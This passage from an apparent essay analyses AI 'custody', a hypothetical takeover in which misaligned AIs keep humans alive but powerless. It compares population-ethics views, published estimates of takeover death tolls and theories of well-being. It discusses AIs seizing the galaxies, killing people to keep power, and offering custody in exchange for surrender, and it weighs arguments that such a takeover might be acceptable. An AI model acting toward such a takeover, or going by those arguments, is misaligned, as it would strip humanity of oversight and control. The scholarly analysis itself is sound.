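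Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, contrasts extinction caused by AI with extinction caused by a giant asteroid. An asteroid could permanently end intelligent life on Earth and leave the galaxies unused, whereas an AI that killed everyone would presumably go on to build a civilisation and colonise space. He calls the AI case a "catastrophe of replacement", an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive but not an astronomical one. To him, a one-year delay in AI that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would be well worth it, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure.

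His argument applies even more strongly to custody, where the eight billion need not die. If the AIs' civilisation is about as good as a human one, comfortable custody makes the universe almost no worse, and the only people with grounds for complaint are those who have lost power.

But an AI civilisation that was only "about as good" as a human one could still fall short by far more than eight billion lives. Barnett cites Bostrom's figure of 10²³ possible future lives. If the AI civilisation were worth 99.9% of that, the shortfall would be equivalent to 10²⁰ lives, more than ten billion times the number of people now alive. For the loss to be no greater than eight billion lives, the two civilisations would have to match in value to within about one part in 12 trillion. Barnett doesn't need to believe they would match that closely. He can say that nobody knows which civilisation would be better,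 so the expected difference is roughly zero. But that follows only if the uncertainty is evenly balanced between the two.

In the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt says he expects nearly all the value in the future to come from agents deliberately trying to create it, since people usually get specific things by aiming at them. Even two agents that both wanted to create good experiences might disagree about which experiences are good, and by one agent's standards, the other could easily get a hundred times less value from the same computing power. He also expects thoughtful humans who reflect for a long time to agree substantially with each other, and to agree less with AIs whose training left them with odd, specific goals.

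Barnett replies that happiness counts the same whether someone creates it for selfish or altruistic reasons, so an AI that gave itself intense pleasure would do as much good as one that gave it to another. Greenblatt answers that purely selfish beings would have no reason to create many more beings, and that current training seems more likely to produce AIs that want certain outcomes in the world than AIs that want pleasant experiences for themselves. This seems to be the main point of disagreement, and it is partly an empirical question about what training does.

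Rohin Shah offers a toy model in the same discussion. It has a million possible sets of values built out of human moral concepts, one of them Shah's own. Human values are a random sample of these sets that is known to include Shah's. The AI's values are another random sample, which may or may not include his. If each sample has a thousand equally weighted members, Shah's values are certain to get a thousandth of the influence over a human-run future. They have only a one in a thousand chance of getting that share in an AI-run future, so their expected share is a millionth. Judged by Shah's values, human control is a thousand times better, even though most humans disagree with him. The size of the gap depends on treating everyone else's values as worthless. If many of the other sets would produce a universe Shah liked nearly as much, the advantage of human control would be much smaller.

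Greenblatt and Shah seem to have the stronger argument as long as at least some people in a human-run future want to fill galaxies with good lives and have the means to do it. If hardly anyone did, both futures would get most of their value from side effects, and Barnett would be about right.

### Which successors would be good enough?

Christiano is less pessimistic than the PepsiCo remark suggests. In a 2018 post, which *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* discusses, he asks when an unaligned AI would be a good successor to humanity. He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it the universe than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth *H*, the successor must be worth at least 0.9*H*.

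Christiano's example of something that might pass is deliberately far-fetched. People simulate the Earth, rerun evolution until a civilisation appears, and give its members control of the real world shortly before they reach humanity's level of maturity. Nobody would have designed these creatures to want what humans want, so they are unaligned in Christiano's sense, but they might care about each other and about the world in ways that people would recognise. The example shows that an AI can have worthwhile goals without anyone having succeeded in putting them there. That remains true even if, as a critic could object, the example relies on alignment after all, because people would approve of such successors only to the extent that they turned out to share human values.

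Christiano guessed at the time that unaligned AI would recover about 25% of the expected value that people lost by building it, though he thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or to above 90%. If *H* is 100 and *h* is 1, raising *a* from 0 to 25 increases the retained fraction only from 0.01 to 0.013, but it increases the total value of the custody outcome from 1 to 26.

In a human-directed future, people could decide that some AI civilisation would do better than they would and hand over most of the galaxies. A future in which people choose well should therefore be at least as good as one in which an AI takes over. Barnett suggests that AIs might outdo humans, but he is comparing them with what humans would probably do, which could be far below *H*. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with conscious, cooperative AIs may turn out to be right. He objects to losing control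 before people understand what is at stake, because they could then neither check whether the AIs are good successors nor refuse bad ones.

### Extinction with and without a successor

Extinction scores *a* only if the AI that causes it goes on to expand. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave no machines to settle the galaxies, so it would score about zero. Compared with that kind of extinction, custody retains (*h* + *a*)/*H*. The value of the AI's civilisation no longer cancels out, and on the linear view the answer depends almost entirely on it.

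In the first row of the table, custody is worth −99, which is slightly better than extinction by the same AI (−100) but far worse than extinction by a pandemic (0). If the AI does half as well as people could have done, custody is worth 51 and the pandemic is still worth 0. So someone who says that custody is "better than extinction" may be making a modest claim about the people spared or a much broader one about the whole universe. Persuading an AI to spare people it would otherwise have killed gains *h*, whatever the AI does elsewhere. Replacing a 1% risk of a pandemic that kills everyone with a 1% risk of AI custody could be very good or very bad, depending on *a*.

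Human survival would also be evidence about the AI. An AI that leaves people alone because it respects other minds is more likely to build something worthwhile than one that kills them for convenience. Learning that an AI had spared humanity could therefore be very good news about the rest of the universe, even though forcing an indifferent AI to spare people would not improve its other plans.

Scoring the pandemic at zero assumes that no other civilisation appears. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. Aliens could matter much more. In a reply to Barnett, Charlie Guthmann points out that if aliens exist, even the asteroid is not an astronomical catastrophe, because they could use the resources that people do not. Human expansion might also prevent other civilisations from evolving.

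Suppose the universe would be worth 100 if people settled every galaxy they could reach, and that if they didn't, aliens would eventually settle 80% of those galaxies and use them 90% as well. If a pandemic killed everyone, the universe would be worth 72. If an AI whose own activities had no value seized everything first and kept people on a reserve, it would be worth 1. Custody's retained fraction is 0.01 compared with extinction by that same AI, but (1 − 72)/(100 − 72), or about −2.5, compared with extinction by the pandemic. An AI that stayed at home, like Tegmark's "Gatekeeper", would do no such damage, since the aliens could have the galaxies whether or not people survived.

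There is no direct evidence that any such aliens exist. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations make their absence more puzzling, because if travel between galaxies is that easy, civilisations from millions of galaxies have had time to reach the Milky Way, and apparently none has. Civilisations may be very rare. If they are common, many of them presumably faced the problem of building AI too, and some will have lost control of it. The galaxies that humanity left unused might then go to one of those AIs.

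## How do different views of future people rank survival and extinction?

An unused galaxy is a loss only if it matters that the people who could have lived there never will. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that it matters enormously, in the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war, a guess that psychologists have since tested. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

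His reason is how much history may lie ahead. The Earth will stay habitable for about another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If the survivors of the 99% war rebuilt the population to 8 billion, and each person lived for a century, 8 × 10¹⁶ people would live over a billion years. Killing the remaining 80 million people as well would prevent all of those lives, which is about ten million times the 7.9 billion that the 99% war ends.

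Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the loss of future happiness. The second group cares little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would object to losing achievements that only later centuries could have produced.

Custody doesn't fit neatly into Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. As in peace, nobody has to die, but unlike the survivors of the 99% war, people in custody can never recover what they lost. Parfit's utilitarian argument mentions only the Earth. On that scale, a happy reserve that lasted a billion years would preserve almost all the value a utilitarian cares about. Custody looks terrible to a utilitarian only if we also count the lives people could have lived in other galaxies.

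### Four views of people who do not exist yet

On the total impersonal view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it. Well-being counts the same whether it goes to people who exist anyway or to people who would otherwise never have existed. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart tested this view by comparing a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million, all equally happy. He couldn't help preferring the larger, but admitted he didn't know how to argue with someone who felt differently.

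Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that population size is a matter of taste. He imagines a king who tells his subjects, the Fervians, that their general happiness is about to rise. The king plans to do this by annexing a city of very happy Martians. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier, and Narveson thinks the Fervians would be right to feel cheated. Having a happy child likewise raises total happiness without making the child happier than before, because the child didn't exist before. Broome (2005) quotes Narveson's later summary: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality, and shares it.

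The strict person-affecting view holds that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody who exists or will exist. Someone who never exists is not worse off for it. The distant future would contain different individuals under custody than under human direction, and none after extinction, so the comparison depends only on the people alive now.

Taken that strictly, the view also ignores future misery, which hardly anyone accepts. Narveson held that parents who know their child would be miserable have a duty not to have it. He argued that a duty to relieve suffering can be broken only if somebody is suffering. If Smith has a miserable child, there is a sufferer whom Smith could have spared, but if Jones has no son, there is nobody whom Jones has failed to make happy. This leads to the asymmetry, the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would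 foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. Frick (2014) also defends it in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, thinks no defence of it succeeds, and concludes that there is about as much reason to fill planets with trillions of happy people as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. Narveson's argument is also only about when someone breaks a duty, so it doesn't show that a world with more happy people is no better.

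A fourth family of views values the continuation of humanity itself. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people are going to die whether or not humanity survives. The difference seems to be that, if it survives, others will outlive them. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) explores why that matters so much. He asks readers to suppose that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Few people would be indifferent, or would weigh the end of all love and creativity against the end of all torture and oppression. Scheffler thinks most would feel profound dismay, because valuing something involves wanting it to last, and because many projects would lose their point. For example, a cancer researcher who knew about the asteroid might well stop working,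 since a cure may be decades away and its value lies in helping great numbers of people over a long time.

Johann Frick reaches a similar conclusion in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it. People treat great paintings and old forests this way, wanting them to survive without wanting as many of them as possible. Frick wants humanity to continue in a flourishing state, not merely to "grimly soldier on", and Scheffler sets a similar condition on the value of survival.

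### Eight billion people on one scale

Some made-up numbers illustrate how far apart these views are. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive when an AI takes over. A person it kills scores 0 from then on, a person in comfortable custody scores 90, and a person in the human-directed future scores 100. If the AI spares people, it keeps 8 billion at a time until the Sun dies in five billion years, which comes to 4 × 10¹⁷ lives of a century each. The human-directed future has the same number of lives around each of 4 × 10²⁰ stars. The example also assumes that every life is worth living, that the population recovers if the AI kills half of it, and that the AI creates nothing good or bad elsewhere.

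To score the view that values humanity's continuation, someone has to choose how many points continuation is worth. The table uses 800 billion, the total that people now alive would score in the human-directed future, and gives custody the full amount. All scores are in billions of points, and *r* is the retained fraction.

| View | Extinction | Custody, half killed | Custody, nobody killed | Human-directed future | *r*, half killed | *r*, nobody killed |
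|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total impersonal | 0 | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 3.6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 2.25 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.25 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Strict person-affecting | 0 | 360 | 720 | 800 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Asymmetry | 0 | 360 | 720 | 800 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Humanity's continuation | 0 | 1,160 | 1,520 | 1,600 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

All four views rank the outcomes in the same order, but they differ on how large the gaps between them are. The value of *r* for peaceful custody ranges from nearly 0 to 0.95.

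The total view seems callous here, since killing four billion people leaves its figures unchanged. But it does subtract the same 360 billion points as the other views. The loss disappears in rounding because it is one part in 100 million of the value of custody. A defender can say that the view takes the deaths exactly as seriously as everyone else does and merely takes something else seriously too. That may not reassure anyone who thinks that killing half of humanity should never be a rounding error. (With a low ceiling on value, the total view could be much kinder to custody.)

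The *r* of 0.90 on the strict person-affecting view assumes a limit to what people alive now could gain. If they could have used the galaxies for the vastly longer and richer lives that Bostrom thinks possible, the human-directed future might be worth 90 million to each of them, and *r* would fall to 0.000001 even if future people are not counted.

With the asymmetry, the table's ranking depends on the assumption that no life is bad. If a life not worth living scores −10, 72 billion such lives would cancel out the 720 billion points that custody gives the living. That is about one in 5.6 million of the lives in this example, and no real society has kept bad lives nearly that rare. The human-directed future is more vulnerable to this problem because it has many more lives that could be bad. If bad lives count against an outcome and good lives never offset them, the asymmetry will probably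 rank extinction above both futures. In a milder version, good lives can cancel out bad ones but can't make creating people better than not creating them. The table's ranking then holds as long as each outcome has enough good lives to cancel out its bad ones.

The scores in the row for humanity's continuation depend on the value assigned to it. If continuation were worth a hundred times as much, custody would score 0.999 with no deaths and 0.995 with half the population dead. If custody received only half the original value, because a humanity that governs nothing isn't fully flourishing, the scores would be 0.70 and 0.48. Someone who also adds up the well-being of all future people ends up near the total view, since no plausible value for continuation comes close to 10³¹.

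Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, raises another objection to the view that humanity's continuation has value of its own. He imagines a future in which every life is barely not worth living, then improves the lives one at a time until every life is barely worth living. Somewhere along this sequence, humanity's survival becomes better than extinction. If only welfare counts, the switch comes where total welfare passes zero. If continuation has value of its own, the switch comes earlier, and survival is better than extinction even though the lives contain more bad than good. Fanciullo thinks that is implausible, and that any rule designed to prevent it would be arbitrary. A defender of Frick could accept the result for cases near zero, much as people accept some hardship to keep a language or a religion alive. The objection hardly affects the managed society, whose people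 are doing well, but it could decide whether survival is better than extinction on a reserve where harvests fail and plagues go untreated.

### How many would die on the way

The column in which half of humanity dies is close to a published estimate. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about 50% of living people in expectation. This combines a roughly 25% chance of literal human extinction with an expected death rate of about 35% in the other 75% of cases (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

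Greenblatt considers three ways a takeover could kill people. The AIs' factories and power plants might make the Earth uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. He expects this to kill about 30% of people on average, with a 15% chance of killing everyone. The AIs might also kill people to win or keep power. If industry hasn't already caused extinction, he expects this to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Finally, the AIs might actively want to kill people or remake them. He thinks this has an 8% chance of causing mass deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

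Greenblatt defines death more broadly than usual. If an AI rewired everybody's brain to approve of it, he would count them all as dead, even if they lived on happily, because they would have become extremely different people without their informed consent.

The estimate is rough, and Greenblatt describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He guesses there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. A commenter who shares many of his intuitions gives no more than a 10–15% chance that they would care about people even a little, in which case the chance of extinction would be far higher than 25%.

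Custody by definition excludes the cases where everyone dies, so the relevant figure is the 35%. On the strict person-affecting view, custody after such a takeover has an *r* of 0.65 × 0.9, or about 0.59. Most of the difference between that and the human-directed future comes from the killing, since being ruled by the AI afterwards takes only 10 points from each survivor.

Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreement about these numbers should change what most people do, even if one person expects 25% of humanity to die and another expects 90%. That is right on the total view, where either death toll is tiny compared with the loss of the galaxies. On the strict person-affecting view, going from 25% to 90% lowers the expected value of a takeover from 0.68 to 0.09, a loss of most of the value at stake.

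### Dying out and being gone

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, and sorts views of extinction by how they evaluate each. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that going extinct involves suffering or early death. On further-loss views, the absence of people afterwards is an additional loss, perhaps a far larger one. Pro-extinctionists mostly agree that a painful extinction process would be bad, but think the world would be better with nobody in it. Torres leans towards an equivalence view, but stresses that the violent deaths of eight billion people would still be unimaginably horrific.

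The strict person-affecting view is an equivalence view. The total view and the views of Scheffler and Frick are further-loss views, although they disagree about what the loss is. Under the asymmetry, the absence of future lives is not bad if all of them would be good, but extinction is better than survival if enough of them would be bad.

Torres applies this division to a superintelligence that ends humanity. If it kills everyone with drones and engineered diseases, all three groups are appalled, apart from a fringe that would welcome even mass murder for the sake of the biosphere. The groups disagree if it instead persuades everyone, with good arguments and no coercion, to stop having children, and the last person dies peacefully about 120 years later. An equivalence theorist would have no objection, a further-loss theorist would still consider it a colossal tragedy, and a pro-extinctionist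 would be pleased.

The example matters for custody because a custodian might well let people die out, as when a study population dwindles through low birth rates. On an equivalence view, custody that ends gently with the present generation is no worse than custody that lasts until the Sun dies.

### Would it be bad if nobody could have children?

Many people find that verdict unbelievable. Suppose that people keep control of their future and live out their lives in comfort, but everyone has become infertile, so humanity will die out within a lifetime. In the table's units, the strict person-affecting view gives this outcome 800, the same as the human-directed future, and gives custody with five billion years of happy generations only 720. The total view ranks custody higher by a factor of 45 million, and the view that values humanity's continuation also ranks it higher, by 1,520 to 800.

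One reply is that the last generation would be miserable. Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife*, expects mass infertility to bring "apathy, anomie, and despair" and to make people lose confidence in the point of many activities. If that lowered each living person's score from 100 to below 90, the person-affecting view would rank custody above extinction after all. A drop that large seems quite likely, because people who knew they were the last would lose much more than the pleasure of raising children.

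But the reply makes the badness of extinction depend on people's mood. A drug that kept the last generation cheerful would remove the objection. Scheffler's own discussion of the asteroid also counts against this use of his argument. He says that what matters to people in the first instance is the event they foresee, and that if it didn't matter to them, they would have nothing to be distressed about, so people who despaired at the last birth would not be worried mainly about their own despair.

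In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) takes a contractualist view, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist cannot reject principles, so she accepts only two of the usual objections to extinction, that it would cause existing people pain or death and that it would traumatise them. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption that merely possible people have no claim to exist. In later work, they also argue that earlier generations made grave sacrifices for their descendants, and that those sacrifices are worthwhile only if the descendants exist and have lives worth living. Survival under custody could meet that condition, unlike extinction through infertility, though someone who died fighting for self-government might feel that even comfortable custody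 fails to achieve what they died for.

### People who owe their existence to custody

The other standard objection to person-affecting views concerns people born after the takeover. Who gets born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive, and an AI that took charge would change both for nearly everyone. Within a few generations, probably nobody alive would have existed if people had kept control, so custody has not made them worse off if their lives are worth living.

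This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit raised about ordinary policies. A society that uses up its resources may leave people poorer two centuries later, but those people would not have existed if it had conserved them, so the policy is worse for none of them. Parfit was sure there was something wrong with such a policy but admitted he had not found the principle that explained why.

In custody the problem is more severe, since the AI might also control who has children. Two managed societies could have the same number of people in each generation, but different individuals in the later ones. In one society the later generations score 90, and in the other they are stunted and lonely and score 10. The strict person-affecting view ranks the two societies equally as long as the people already alive do equally well in both. This result is very hard to accept, whether or not empty galaxies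 matter.

A defender might answer that people born in custody have a complaint about what happens to them after birth. The AI could free them or treat them better on any day of their lives, and each day it does neither is worse for people who already exist. That seems correct, and it explains how custody could wrong every generation that lives under it. It helps less with ranking whole futures, because a person choosing today between the society that scores 90 and the one that scores 10 is still choosing between different sets of people.

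Parfit (2017), in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, later proposed that an outcome can be worse even when it is worse for no one, while giving more weight to large benefits for individuals than to tiny benefits spread over many people. We can use such a principle to condemn the society that scores 10, but doing so gives moral weight to the well-being of people whose existence depends on the choice. Once those people count, it is hard to explain why the people who would have lived in the human-directed future don't count at all, and *r* starts to fall from 0.90 towards the total view's figure. How far it falls depends on how much weight we give to creating more people rather than making whoever exists better off.

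### Choosing while unsure

Few people should be certain of any of these views. One response is to average the retained fractions. Someone equally confident in each of the table's four rows would get 0.69 for peaceful custody. But like the earlier average of bounded and unbounded views, this assumes that every view has the same amount at stake.

A natural alternative is to use the value of a living person in custody as a common unit, since every view in the table sets it at 90 points. On that scale, the total view has 1.6 × 10³¹ at stake and the strict person-affecting view only 800. Even 99% confidence in the person-affecting view then leaves *r* at about 2 × 10⁻²¹. The result would change noticeably only if confidence in the total view were below roughly one in 10²⁸, and nobody can be that sure of anything in ethics. A third policy is to act on whichever view seems most likely and ignore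 the rest. This avoids the enormous numbers, but a change from 49% to 51% confidence could then reverse a decision about the whole future.

On all four views, it is better to reduce the number of people killed in a takeover if doing so doesn't make the takeover more likely and the survivors' lives are good. The views can conflict when saving lives means giving up control. Suppose an AI offers comfortable custody in return for surrender, and resistance has a 10% chance of securing the human-directed future and a 90% chance of getting everyone killed. On the strict person-affecting view, surrender is better by 0.90 to 0.10, and anyone who mainly wants humanity to continue would also choose it. On the total view, resistance is better by a factor of more than 10¹⁹ if the AI's part of the universe contains nothing of value. Splitting one's confidence between the views doesn't produce a compromise,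 because people must either surrender or resist.

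## Would life be good for people who are cared for but powerless?

How good life would be in a comfortable managed society depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit divided the answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* still uses that division. In the society considered here, people have friends and families as well as safety and wealth.

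### Pleasure, desire and lists

Hedonists define well-being as the balance of pleasure over pain, so they don't value power for its own sake. To them, powerlessness in the managed society would be bad only if it made people sad or deprived them of pleasure, for example because their allotment of matter was too small for longer lives or larger minds. A superintelligence would probably be much better than any parliament at making people happy, so a hedonist could easily rate a life in custody above most lives in a free society.

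John Stuart Mill's version of hedonism gives slightly stronger grounds for objecting to custody. Mill thought that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and that "competent judges" who have experienced both can tell which are better. Perhaps the satisfaction of running one's own country is one of the higher pleasures. But after a few generations of custody, nobody alive would have experienced it, so no competent judges would be left.

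On a desire theory, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Those who want humanity to govern itself are therefore worse off in custody, even if they find it pleasant, while those who never cared about politics may lose nothing. The loss could be large in the first generation, especially on versions of the theory that give priority to desires about one's life as a whole. It would shrink as children grew up wanting what custody provides.

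It would be suspiciously convenient for an AI custodian if satisfying more desires always made a life better, because the AI could then improve people's lives by giving them cravings that were easy to satisfy. Parfit imagined a free, always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. On this view, it would be a good idea to become addicted. Another standard case is an orphan raised in a monastery, who chooses to stay a monk because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener outside. Someone born in custody would be in much the same position, with little idea of what self-government would be like.

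Some desire theorists respond that the best life is the one a person would want if fully informed. By that standard, people in custody lack the best life if they would want self-rule once they understood it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, on a desire theory people benefit only from satisfying desires they actually have, so giving power to people who don't want it would still not benefit them.

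Objective list theorists think some things are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. Knowledge and friendship are common examples, and the managed society could supply plenty of both. Philosophers who put autonomy on the list usually mean living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, and a custodian could allow this by letting people choose their own partners, religions and pastimes. But people would have no say in the rules or in the future of the species. Anyone who thinks this lack ruins their lives has to add collective self-rule to the list. Others could say that self-rule matters for some reason other than welfare, as many defenders of political freedom do.

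### The experience machine

The best-known argument that feeling happy is not enough for a good life comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. A person connected to it might believe they were writing a great poem, or loving someone and being loved in return, and would not remember having plugged in. In Nozick's 1989 version, people connect for life, and friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, so nobody has to stay outside to help others.

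Most people refuse to plug into the experience machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants refused in a study by Weijers, as did 71% in a study by Hindriks and Douven that used a shorter version of the scenario. If they are right to refuse, a good life must include something besides pleasant experiences. For decades, philosophers treated the thought experiment as a decisive argument against hedonism.

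Later experiments weakened it. Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already connected to an experience machine and could leave. When the life outside was a cell in a maximum-security prison, only 13% chose reality. When he told participants nothing about the life outside, or told them that they were really rich artists in Monaco, they split about evenly. If people valued reality for its own sake, more of them should have chosen to return to it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) attributes the original refusals partly to risk aversion and partly to status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are.

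Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half their life on the machine, and 55% of his participants thought the stranger should choose the machine. He also found that 34% of those who refused Nozick's original offer had ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. His participants were marketing and philosophy students, so the exact percentages may not hold for other groups.

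Nozick's argument probably still has some force. Other philosophers have removed the decision to plug in and compared two lives that feel identical from the inside, one real and one simulated. When Rowland asked participants about such a pair, more than 90% said that a stranger should choose the real life. But he didn't let them answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would give.

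Unlike people in an experience machine, people in the managed society have real friends and grow real tomatoes. Someone who agrees with Nozick could think that they live very well, provided that the AI doesn't deceive them about anything important. If the AI also gave them something to lift their mood, the closest comparison would be an experiment in which Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive. In that experiment, 53% were willing to take the pill, compared with 29% for the machine.

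Status quo bias is more of a problem, because it could distort anyone's judgement of custody. People today belong to a species that has always run its own affairs, and they may recoil from custody partly because it is unfamiliar. People born into custody might refuse freedom for the same reason. Suppose it turned out that a benevolent AI had secretly managed human affairs since 1800, and that removing it would make everyone somewhat poorer and sicker. A person who would leave it in place, but who would fight to stop one from taking over tomorrow, should wonder how much of their objection is habit. (They might also just dislike takeovers, which is reasonable.)

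### Sources of meaning that an AI could not take over

People with pleasant lives sometimes complain that their lives lack meaning. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2010) argues that meaning is a separate good from happiness and morality, and that it comes from loving things worthy of love and actively engaging with them. Someone bored by valuable work lacks meaning, as does someone thrilled to smoke pot all day.

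Wolf tests the idea on Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever. In the philosopher Richard Taylor's version, the gods take pity on him and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thinks his life is now very good. Wolf can imagine only two ways the drug might work. It either deludes Sisyphus into seeing something in stone-rolling that isn't there, or dulls his mind so that he can't see how futile the task is. In both cases he has lost something, although she allows that he may still be better off happy.

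A custodian wouldn't need to make people love anything so pointless. Wolf counts caring for a disabled partner or frail parent as a worthy project, along with philosophy and basketball. But an AI could do the caring and the philosophy better. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls this condition "post-instrumental", meaning that nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes the "shallow redundancy" of people who have lost their jobs from a "deep redundancy" that extends to self-improvement. People would have no need to exercise if tiny robots could condition their bodies overnight, or to study if an AI could edit knowledge directly into their brains.

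Deep redundancy is a serious problem under Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning in life. *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life* quotes a passage in which Metz ties meaning to using one's reason in ways directed towards the fundamental conditions of human existence. On Hammerton's account, the theory also requires that a person's efforts produce value, and Bostrom concedes that people in his utopia would fail this condition. He replies that they could still love and appreciate the good around them, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has now, and asks why that wouldn't be enough. They could also take on challenges an AI had designed for them, which he calls "artificial purpose".

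Wolf's theory suggests an answer to Bostrom, because she holds that recognising and approving of something valuable isn't enough for meaning and that one has to do something about it. But her examples show how much meaningful activity would survive. She describes staying up all night to sew a butterfly costume for her daughter. An AI could sew a better one in minutes, but it couldn't make one that the girl's mother had stayed up to make. It also matters who visits a brother in hospital. However capable machines become, people would keep a role in activities like these, but they would lose it where only the result matters, as in the search for a cure for cancer.

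How much of a good life this leaves will vary from person to person. A grandmother devoted to her family might hardly notice the change, but a surgeon who lost her work at forty might feel that her life had ended then.

### Losing usefulness and losing control

People would become redundant in any fully automated society, including one they governed themselves. The central problem in Bostrom's book arises even though the book assumes that the development of superintelligence goes well. Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, isn't writing about an AI takeover either. He thinks work is bad for most people most of the time and wants to hasten its end, but he worries about automation spreading to the rest of life. He lists five threats: automating technologies block human achievement, make the world harder to understand, monopolise attention, manipulate and dominate people, and turn them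 into "moral patients", who passively receive well-being instead of acting to change things.

The fear that people will become moral patients sounds the most like custody. Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, illustrates it with the film *Wall-E*, in which robots carry obese passengers around a spaceship on motorised chairs and bring them endless junk food and entertainment. The robots seem to care sincerely about the passengers. Danaher compares moral agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. People could let it waste away under a human government too, if machines made passivity comfortable enough.

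Danaher's preferred remedy for the "achievement gap" he diagnoses is for people to pursue achievement in virtual worlds. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* accepts his diagnosis but rejects the remedy, arguing that a life without paid work can be meaningful enough in other ways. An AI custodian could build the virtual worlds or support other activities, such as choirs and football leagues, and would have no obvious reason to refuse.

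| What makes life good | Automated society that people govern | Managed society under custody |
|---|---|---|
| Health, comfort and pleasure | Kept | Kept |
| Friendship, love and family | Kept | Kept, if the AI leaves private life alone |
| Games, music and gardening | Kept | Kept |
| Being needed for food, cures or discoveries | Lost, unless people reserve some tasks for themselves | Lost, unless the AI reserves some tasks for people |
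| Deciding on laws and on humanity's future | Kept | Lost |

Only the last row is unique to custody, but control also affects the row above it. A self-governing society could decide that only humans may be judges or surgeons, accepting some worse results so that people have something important to do. It could reverse the decision if too many patients died. People in the managed society could only ask the AI to step back, and it might agree one year and change its mind the next.

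For most individuals, the direct loss in the last row might be small. One person among eight billion already has almost no influence over humanity's future, and people don't generally think this ruins their lives. A defender of self-rule could reply that people value belonging to a community that decides its own fate, much as a football supporter shares in a victory without playing. Even so, the supporter's own health, marriage and friendships probably matter more to how well his life goes.

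### Responsibility in a nursing home

Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, ran an experiment that gave some residents of a Connecticut nursing home a little more control. The home's administrator told the residents of one floor that they were responsible for themselves, let them make choices and gave each of them a plant to look after. On another floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents, and the nurses watered the plants. The residents with more responsibility became more alert, active and happy than the others.

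When the two psychologists returned 18 months later, 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, against 13 of the 44 in the comparison group. They first reported this difference as statistically strong, but corrected a miscalculation in 1978. A gap that large would arise by chance 5% to 10% of the time.

The study has other weaknesses. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* records that each treatment went to a single floor. A kinder nurse or a livelier group of friends on one floor could therefore have produced the result. The same entry lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%.

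If the effect is real, it is fairly good news about custody. The staff ran the building throughout and could have watered the plants just as well themselves. The residents seem to have benefited from a modest, almost artificial responsibility that the people in charge chose to give them. A custodian could give everyone responsibilities like that.

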